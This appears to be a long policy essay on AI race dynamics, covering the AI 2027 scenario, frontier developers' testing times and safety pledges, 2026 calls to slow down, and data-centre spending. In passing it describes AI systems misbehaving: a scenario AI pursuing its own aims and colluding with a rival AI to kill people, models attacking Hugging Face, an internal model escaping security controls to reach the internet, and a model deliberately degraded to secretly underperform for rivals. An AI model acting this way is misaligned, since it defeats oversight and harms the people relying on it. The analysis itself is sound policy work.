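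In the story, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. They pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028, as *Introducing AI 2027* summarises. The American government draws the developers closer without fully nationalising them. China steals the leading American model and stays almost level.

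The endings diverge when staff at OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. China is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using the system.

- **Race:** The committee carries on, and Agent-4 helps to build a successor that serves its own aims. The American and Chinese superintelligences later negotiate what looks like a peace treaty between the two countries. It is really a deal between the AIs, which kill nearly everyone in 2030.
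- **Slowdown:** The committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and discovers what it has been doing. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds safer systems that are easier to understand. Meanwhile, the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of weaker American companies so that it can stay ahead of China.

The two endings start with the same American lead but differ in whether the committee uses it for safety. In the slowdown ending, the government also has to concentrate American compute to keep the lead. The story illustrates the case for a single national project better than the case for a treaty, but it also shows a drawback of such a project, since the slowdown leaves a small group in control of superintelligence. A one-month lead might have made the same decision much harder, but the authors have no way to calculate the shortest lead that would be enough.

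Slowing down is also easier in this story because OpenBrain has no close American competitor. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two other American companies are only a month behind. The authors thought this was closer to the real situation at the start of 2026.

The authors have since recommended a slowdown themselves, in Plan A. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and for superintelligence to 2034. By mid-2026 they judged that real progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. If that pace continued, superintelligence would arrive between about spring 2028 and spring 2029. But the comparison mostly covers the gradual early part of the story, and a large error is more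 likely in the later part, when AIs speed up their own development.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that stories like *AI 2027* are practically marketing for companies that want investors to think AGI is imminent. He also thinks some of its talking points have caught on in Washington. If so, the story could encourage the race it warns about, much as exaggerated reports of Soviet missiles encouraged an arms race in the 1950s. His criticism of the dates has lost some force, because real progress was fairly close to the story's pace in the mid-2026 comparison. Other critics find the race ending believable but think the slowdown ending depends on too much good luck.

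A set of scenarios makes it easier to see which policies would work in more than one future. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, uses five: a plateau, a few dominant companies, an arms race between the United States and China, international diplomacy, and a takeoff in which AIs improve themselves. It warns governments against preparing for only one of them. But these futures can overlap, and the scenario in *AI 2027* is dangerous because the arms race and the takeoff happen together. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios, including a "Cold War 2" in which AI development spread across many developers strengthens China and other American rivals. That is a drawback of having many developers even if none of them loses control of its AI.

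### Surveys and the missing comparison

Nobody appears to have asked a sample of experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe separately for a two-nation race, a single national project and a multilateral project. Estimates of the overall risk from AI can't replace this comparison. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 10% and thinks a race is 75% likely and a joint project 25% likely. These figures are consistent with a 12% risk in a race and 4% in a joint project, but also with 8% in a race and 16% in a joint project.

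Even separate estimates for each arrangement could be misleading. The United States and China might agree to a joint project only after a frightening accident or under unusually careful leaders, and either would affect the risk under any arrangement. A useful survey would ask experts to assume the same leaders and level of AI capability in each case, and vary only who was building the system. It would also need to specify whether a single national project had a foreign rival close behind.

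Surveys of the public could show whether voters would support a slowdown, but they can't measure how dangerous each arrangement is. The wording matters a great deal. When asked whether the United States should slow down, a respondent may assume that China would do the same. Adding "even if China does not" makes the question about holding back alone, the outcome each state fears most in a trust dilemma. A person could reasonably answer yes to the first version and no to the second. Similarly, "a national AI project" could mean a new public laboratory or a government takeover of OpenAI, and people might support one but not the other.

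## What developers do under competition

Developers have already had to choose between testing a model longer and launching it sooner. Their test schedules, written policies and release dates are better evidence than an exercise, because real money depended on them. But every frontier developer has close rivals, so nobody can compare these developers with one that has no close rivals.

### Testing time and release dates

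The best-known evidence of shorter safety tests is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), says OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to just days. GPT-4 had six months of testing in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a tester calling the new pace "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. All these accounts rest on the same eight people, who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. People who talk to journalists may be unusually unhappy with their employer, but eight is too many to dismiss as one person's grievance.

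The outlets that repeated the story disagreed about which rivals were pressing OpenAI. City AM named the American companies Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) named open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. Either account is plausible because American rivals had multiplied since 2023 and DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised Washington three months earlier.

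Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gave a less alarming explanation. It says that OpenAI's models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so the company has built automated tests that can keep up and still has experts do slower studies. An update to a familiar model may well need less testing time than GPT-4 did. However, automated tests find only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, and people need time to discover new kinds.

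Release dates are even harder to interpret. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These dates don't show how long each model was tested, because Google could have tested all four at once for three months and then launched them one after another. To measure testing time, we would need to know when each model finished training, when staff started using it and how many hours testers spent on it. A short interval between releases does give the developer less time to learn from the public's use of one model before it launches the next.

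### Promises that depend on rivals

In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI also said it may relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected anyway.

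The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already download an unguarded model that helps them build a weapon, refusing the same help in a second model prevents little harm. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's dangerous system doesn't make OpenAI's own any less likely to escape, and a second dangerous system adds another chance of disaster.

A clause like this also lets developers weaken their safeguards in response to the least careful developer. Suppose two developers' safeguards rate 9 out of 10, and a third developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4. The first two could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group makes safety recommendations, the company's leaders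 can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards that would keep its risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

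Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer weakening a written safety promise and naming competition as a reason. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help. Anthropic's statement didn't specify whether the competitors were American or Chinese.

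Anthropic had revised a promise before. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment and that its policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. The policy did not include the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised.

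In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers consider the 2026 change a broken commitment, and that some now think no developer's safety promises are worth anything. That loss of trust is harmful even if Anthropic remains as careful as before, because rivals in a trust dilemma can't rely on a pledge that a company may withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

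### How Chinese developers release their models

Much less is publicly known about how Chinese companies test their models before launch than about what they release. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights 11 days after launching the model, a short time in which to find a serious problem. While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can monitor its use, fix it or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, other people can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy.

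Open weights also help with safety, because outsiders can study a model without its developer's permission. This is why CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro. But outside tests that begin after a model's release are too late to stop it. Some American developers allow outside tests before release. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, described to Congress the tests that the company does with a US government institute before launching its models, although Anthropic alone decides whether to launch. He also cited the company's tests of DeepSeek's models as evidence that developers should be more open about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so an independent comparison of both countries' safety tests would be more convincing.

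Companies may publish weights quickly for reasons other than rivalry with the United States. In a comment to the American government, OpenAI (2024) listed brand, recruitment and attracting outside developers among companies' usual motives. A Chinese company could have all of these even if it had no American competitor.

Chinese releases can still affect American safeguards, because an open model with dangerous abilities and weak protections is the situation OpenAI's clause covers. News Anyway reports that Kimi K3 led some American officials to call for limits on access to Chinese models. Thirty-two companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta but not Anthropic, signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open weights.

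### Restraint, and whether it pays

Developers sometimes hold models back even when they have rivals. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages so that people could look for misuse, and published the full weights only after seeing no significant harm. A year later it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. It said this made misuse easier to stop and would also bring in money for research. Because the cautious choice was also profitable, GPT-3 is weak evidence that a developer will give anything up for safety.

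Anthropic's delay of Mythos is stronger evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is Anthropic's own account, but if it is roughly right, intense competition didn't prevent a delay of about four months.

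Some restrictions also hurt competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to make its Claude Fable 5 model secretly perform worse for people using it to train rival models. After researchers protested, it apologised and promised to make such restrictions visible, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. An employee of one startup said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

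Amodei believes that competition can reward safety, and calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

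In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the benefits of Anthropic's lead outweigh the harms. The lead encourages other developers to copy Anthropic's safety practices, but it also encourages them to build superintelligence sooner. He adds that a recruit may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what job applicants want.

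A safety practice has spread between competitors in at least one clear case. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and OpenAI quickly made the same promise. Evaluators are visible to the public and reduce a company's lead only slightly. A long pause would reduce it far more, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because its competitors hadn't made one. Competition may therefore spread safety practices much more easily when they take away little of a developer's lead.

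### The call to slow down

In June 2026, Amodei was still asking for regulation rather than a slower pace of development. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside tests and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

On 28 July, employees of the leading American developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that "each company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), it had 1,134 signatures on the first day and official support from Anthropic and OpenAI.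 Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Google's head of AI safety. The statement asked for the option to slow down later, so signing it required no immediate sacrifice from their companies.

OpenAI slowed some of its own work in August. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the July incident and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and expand monitoring. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it covered.

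In early September, Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that his employer and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. A colleague who had left shortly before him accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down.

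Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that a more capable version of the agents in the July incident could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how advanced AI might go wrong. Now, he argues, an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

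1. Every frontier company admits permanent outside evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, since the others require competitors or governments to act too.

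Dario Amodei's main rivals agreed with his essay within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", TheWrap reported. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward". He connected it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and could coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard.

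Musk and Altman had different things in mind, though. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would help against misuse but do little about loss of control, which can begin inside the company. Altman's version covers loss of control better, because OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work will be safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman also said that companies needn't wait for a new law, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

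### Whom a slowdown would protect

Critics quickly objected that the rules Amodei wanted would secure Anthropic's position and hold back smaller companies. After Amodei's second essay in November, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that incumbents would write the rules for frontier developers and then shut everyone else out. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei says nothing about keeping regulators under control.

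It is reasonable to suspect that a coordinated slowdown would favor the leading developers. Amodei writes that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is easiest to accept for a company that is already ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a frontier dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies would keep their lead if everyone slowed down equally.

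But whether a slowdown would be safer depends more on the details of the rules than on the companies' motives. A common limit would give Anthropic more time to test its models even if it supported the limit to protect its profits. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would leave most small companies alone, while rules that take a large legal department to follow would protect the incumbents without necessarily making their models safer. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to insist that independent officials write the rules.

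### What the companies did afterwards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, according to Tech Trenches. Later that month, OpenAI paused training again. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the pause to reports of AI agents going rogue. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it came after an internal model got past security controls and reached the internet. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

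The public saw little sign of a slower pace that autumn. Google released its four models, and OpenAI had a new version of Astra on the market by mid-November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. These releases don't prove that the companies were insincere, since a model launched in November may have finished training before the essay.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and do more work on its alignment. It was also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models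 to improve safety* reports, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original training date or can check when the work is ready. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month, which makes the delay more believable because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

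A real delay can still have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that postponing the training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Research continues in the meantime, so most of the progress isn't lost. Waiting before a new model may help with research does more, because it interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development. These are Lifland's median estimates:

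| Waiting period | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI is accelerating its own progress. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown and argues that it would need China's agreement, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. But he thinks a short wait has the benefit of giving a company practice in slowing down.

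OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, suggests limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before they pass each threshold. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost." It also describes the trust dilemma, in which the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers are following similar standards.

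The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. Amodei's outside evaluators would do more to resolve the dilemma if every company let them in, since each could then learn from an independent source whether the others had slowed down.

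### Which rival matters

Rivalry between American companies, rivalry with China and plain ambition would all lead developers to shorten tests and release models often. All three could have grown between 2023, when OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, and 2025, when tests lasted days, so comparing those tests can't separate their effects. A dated list of testing times for every model would help. For instance, if most of the reduction in testing time had come before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese competition could hardly have been the main cause.

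The companies' own explanations for the race are not much help, since they let a company avoid defending its own wish to be first. In his September essay, Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom, while Anthropic's policy paper on 2028 focuses on the danger of a Chinese victory.

Amodei says that the top American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. A company deciding whether to test for another six weeks therefore has more to fear from a domestic competitor than from a Chinese one. China probably matters more to decisions about longer delays, and to whether Washington would be willing to slow all the American companies together.

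The threat of foreign espionage can even lengthen a delay. Anthropic postponed a training run partly to make its model harder to steal, and Chinese spies are among those most capable of stealing it. A company worried only about American competitors would have less reason to wait for better security.

Developers might hurry even in a project with no competitors. Amodei writes that he feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Investors also expect a return on developers' enormous spending on computing power. Bostrom's argument about risky surgery would support hurrying in such a project.

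OpenAI's pauses in August and September are the best evidence that a developer can stop work despite competition. Both pauses followed security incidents, and OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would stop too. NASA also paused for a long time after the Apollo 1 fire, during the race to the Moon. Fear of an accident can therefore outweigh fear of falling behind, at least for a few weeks after something has gone wrong.

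If domestic rivalry is the main reason developers keep safety tests short, a rule binding every American developer could lengthen the tests by several months without a deal with China. Merging the developers could do the same, but only if the leaders of the merged project wanted to use the extra time for testing. If the main reason is ambition, the same executives would hurry just as much if they ran a single project.

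## Data-centre investment, timelines and testing time

Developers order computing power long before they use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The contracts it has already signed therefore partly determine how fast it can train models next year, and it would still owe most of the money due under them if it slowed down.

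### What the companies are building

AI Frontiers notes that President Trump backed Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI, the day after he took office in January 2025. OpenAI's main partners are the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Companies measure data centres by their electrical power, and one gigawatt could supply about 750,000 American homes. OpenAI says it has already reached its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts, but that total includes capacity that nobody has built yet, since The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that it had contracted three of the ten in the previous 90 days. OpenAI's services ran on 1.9 gigawatts of servers at the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter*.

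The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, will have eight buildings and about 1.2 gigawatts. Two buildings were running in March 2026. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* explains that the companies dropped a plan that month to expand the site to about two gigawatts, after trouble with financing and power and a winter outage that affected the cooling equipment. LeMagIT reported that the companies were abandoning the whole campus. Oracle called such reports false and said the rest of the site was on schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranks Abilene first among data-centre projects under construction in Texas.

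Two later sites are larger. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that construction of Stargate Frontier, also in Texas, was well advanced by October 2026, and that in November the state permitted a gas plant of almost 2.6 gigawatts to power it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a third campus, in New Mexico, will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100 chips by the end of 2028. The largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would normally allow takes about two years on 16 H100s. The New Mexico campus could finish it in about three minutes if the work were divided perfectly among its chips.

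Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to data centres through 2045. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year.

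Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. In February 2025, Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years, roughly a quarter of what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026 alone. American export controls also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so even one with Alphabet's budget couldn't build the same data centres.

### Customers, American rivals and China

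Trump presented Stargate as a way to secure American supremacy in AI. LeMagIT argues that it mainly served OpenAI's wish to stop depending on Microsoft's servers. Both could be true, since a company can use a national goal to win support for something it wants anyway.

Customers pay for much of the growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at eight times a year in 2026. CNA reports in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* that Anthropic told investors it needs its long contracts because demand for advanced AI will probably exceed the supply of compute.

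Anthropic uses most of its compute to try to build better models than its competitors. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of that went on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion, so existing demand explains why investors will pay for data centres.

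An American AI company's closest competitors are usually other American companies. When OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering the space, so a site that one American developer drops may pass to another. Nobody can say how much these companies would spend if China had no AI industry, but based on the figures, I think they would still spend most of what they spend now. Rivalry with China probably has more effect on what the US government does for them. If so, better relations with China wouldn't stop them from building data centres, and an agreement between the two governments would have to limit the companies directly.

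### How compute brings AGI closer

More compute speeds up AI development by letting developers train larger models, try more ideas on small ones, and run more AI systems as researchers. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measure a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed this measure and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

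In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the compute used for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. In the long run, this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute)

where γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at half their former exponential rate, say twofold a year instead of fourfold, the horizon also grows at half its former rate and doubles every 14 months.

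Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as predicted, though the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. A slowdown in investment could therefore postpone the most dangerous abilities by years while barely affecting the next few products.

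The forecast assumes that compute limits research and labour doesn't, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by AI researchers. *METR Time Horizons* also objects that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 even though compute didn't grow any faster, because developers found better ways to use reinforcement learning. If models' time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven, they would end up about ten times longer than the old trend implied. If developers can find more such methods, limits on compute will delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

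### AI that helps to build AI

The best evidence on AI labour comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

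METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. Most of this contribution came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. METR also saw no serious shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

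Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. The test scores may also exaggerate the speed-up, because they cover tasks that are easy to mark and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

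Part of the result comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, according to IFP, but METR could include three internal models that finished training between July and October. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). A government that judges a race by released models could therefore miss a large change in its pace.

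Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which seems hard to reconcile with the company being only twice as fast. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, but even a real twelvefold gain could have a modest effect. An extension of Whitfill and colleagues' model makes research input depend on compute and labour. If labour had a weight of 0.3, 12 times as much labour would multiply that input by 12^0.3, or about 2.1, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

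Google DeepMind's account has been less consistent. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models. He gave no figure and also credited investments made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. The two statements are compatible if AI helps with every new model but improvements get harder to find. METR's estimate deserves more weight than either because outsiders produced it from internal data, but it covers only one company.

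If AI labour drives progress, compute matters even more in a race between countries, because a country with 16 times its rival's compute can run far more AI researchers as well as train larger models. The American lead could then grow, unless China stole the models or trained its own well enough on their outputs.

### What a faster pace does to a lead

An example shows when extra investment creates time for testing. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI takes three years, because 10³ is 1,000. If it grows fivefold a year, AGI takes log 1,000 / log 5, or about 4.3 years. At the faster rate, AGI arrives about 15 months sooner.

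If a rival is seven months behind at the slower pace, the leader has about 2.6 times the rival's effective compute.

| Growth of effective compute | Leader reaches AGI | Rival reaches AGI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fivefold a year | 4.3 years | 4.9 years | 7 months |
| Leader tenfold, rival fivefold | 3 years | 4.9 years | 22 months |
| Both tenfold a year | 3 years | 3.4 years | 5 months |

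If only the leader speeds up, it can test its AGI for 15 months, start using it on the date originally expected for its arrival, and still be seven months ahead. If the rival speeds up equally, both AGIs arrive early and the leader loses that extra testing time. Its lead also shrinks to five months, because the rival closes the same gap faster. Safety researchers outside the two projects also lose more than a year of working time before AGI arrives.

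Even in the leader's best case, the finished system could escape during those 15 months, or a spy could steal it. If the 15 months of research came before anyone built the system, they wouldn't carry those risks, but researchers would have only weaker models to study.

Chip limits make it harder for China to match an increase in American spending. American companies can match one another's spending much more easily, since they buy from the same suppliers and raise money from the same investors. Extra spending by one company is therefore unlikely to give it much extra time for testing. Extra spending by all of them could lengthen the American lead over China, but they could use that lead for testing only if something stopped them from racing each other.

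### Bills to pay and tests to run

Anthropic's contracts give it a reason to release models quickly. In September 2026 it planned to spend $518 billion on infrastructure, and about 80% of that was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. However, about 80% of its revenue depended on how much customers used its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the equipment, more than twice its annualised revenue in mid-2026.

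Under one agreement, Anthropic may pay for equipment from the chip company Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion in notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount.

A delay is still possible despite these obligations. Anthropic announced its postponed training run and its 14-day wait after taking on most of them. As long as demand exceeds supply, it can sell any compute it isn't using for training. The pressure not to delay would be much greater if demand weakened, because the company would need an impressive new model to fill its data centres. Investors are already nervous. According to Xataka, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October over its spending plans.

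More compute also makes careful work easier, because a company can run more tests in the same number of days and have other AIs monitor its agents. Anthropic says it screens every action its research agents take. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A developer short of compute would have to take the capacity for this monitoring from its customers or researchers.

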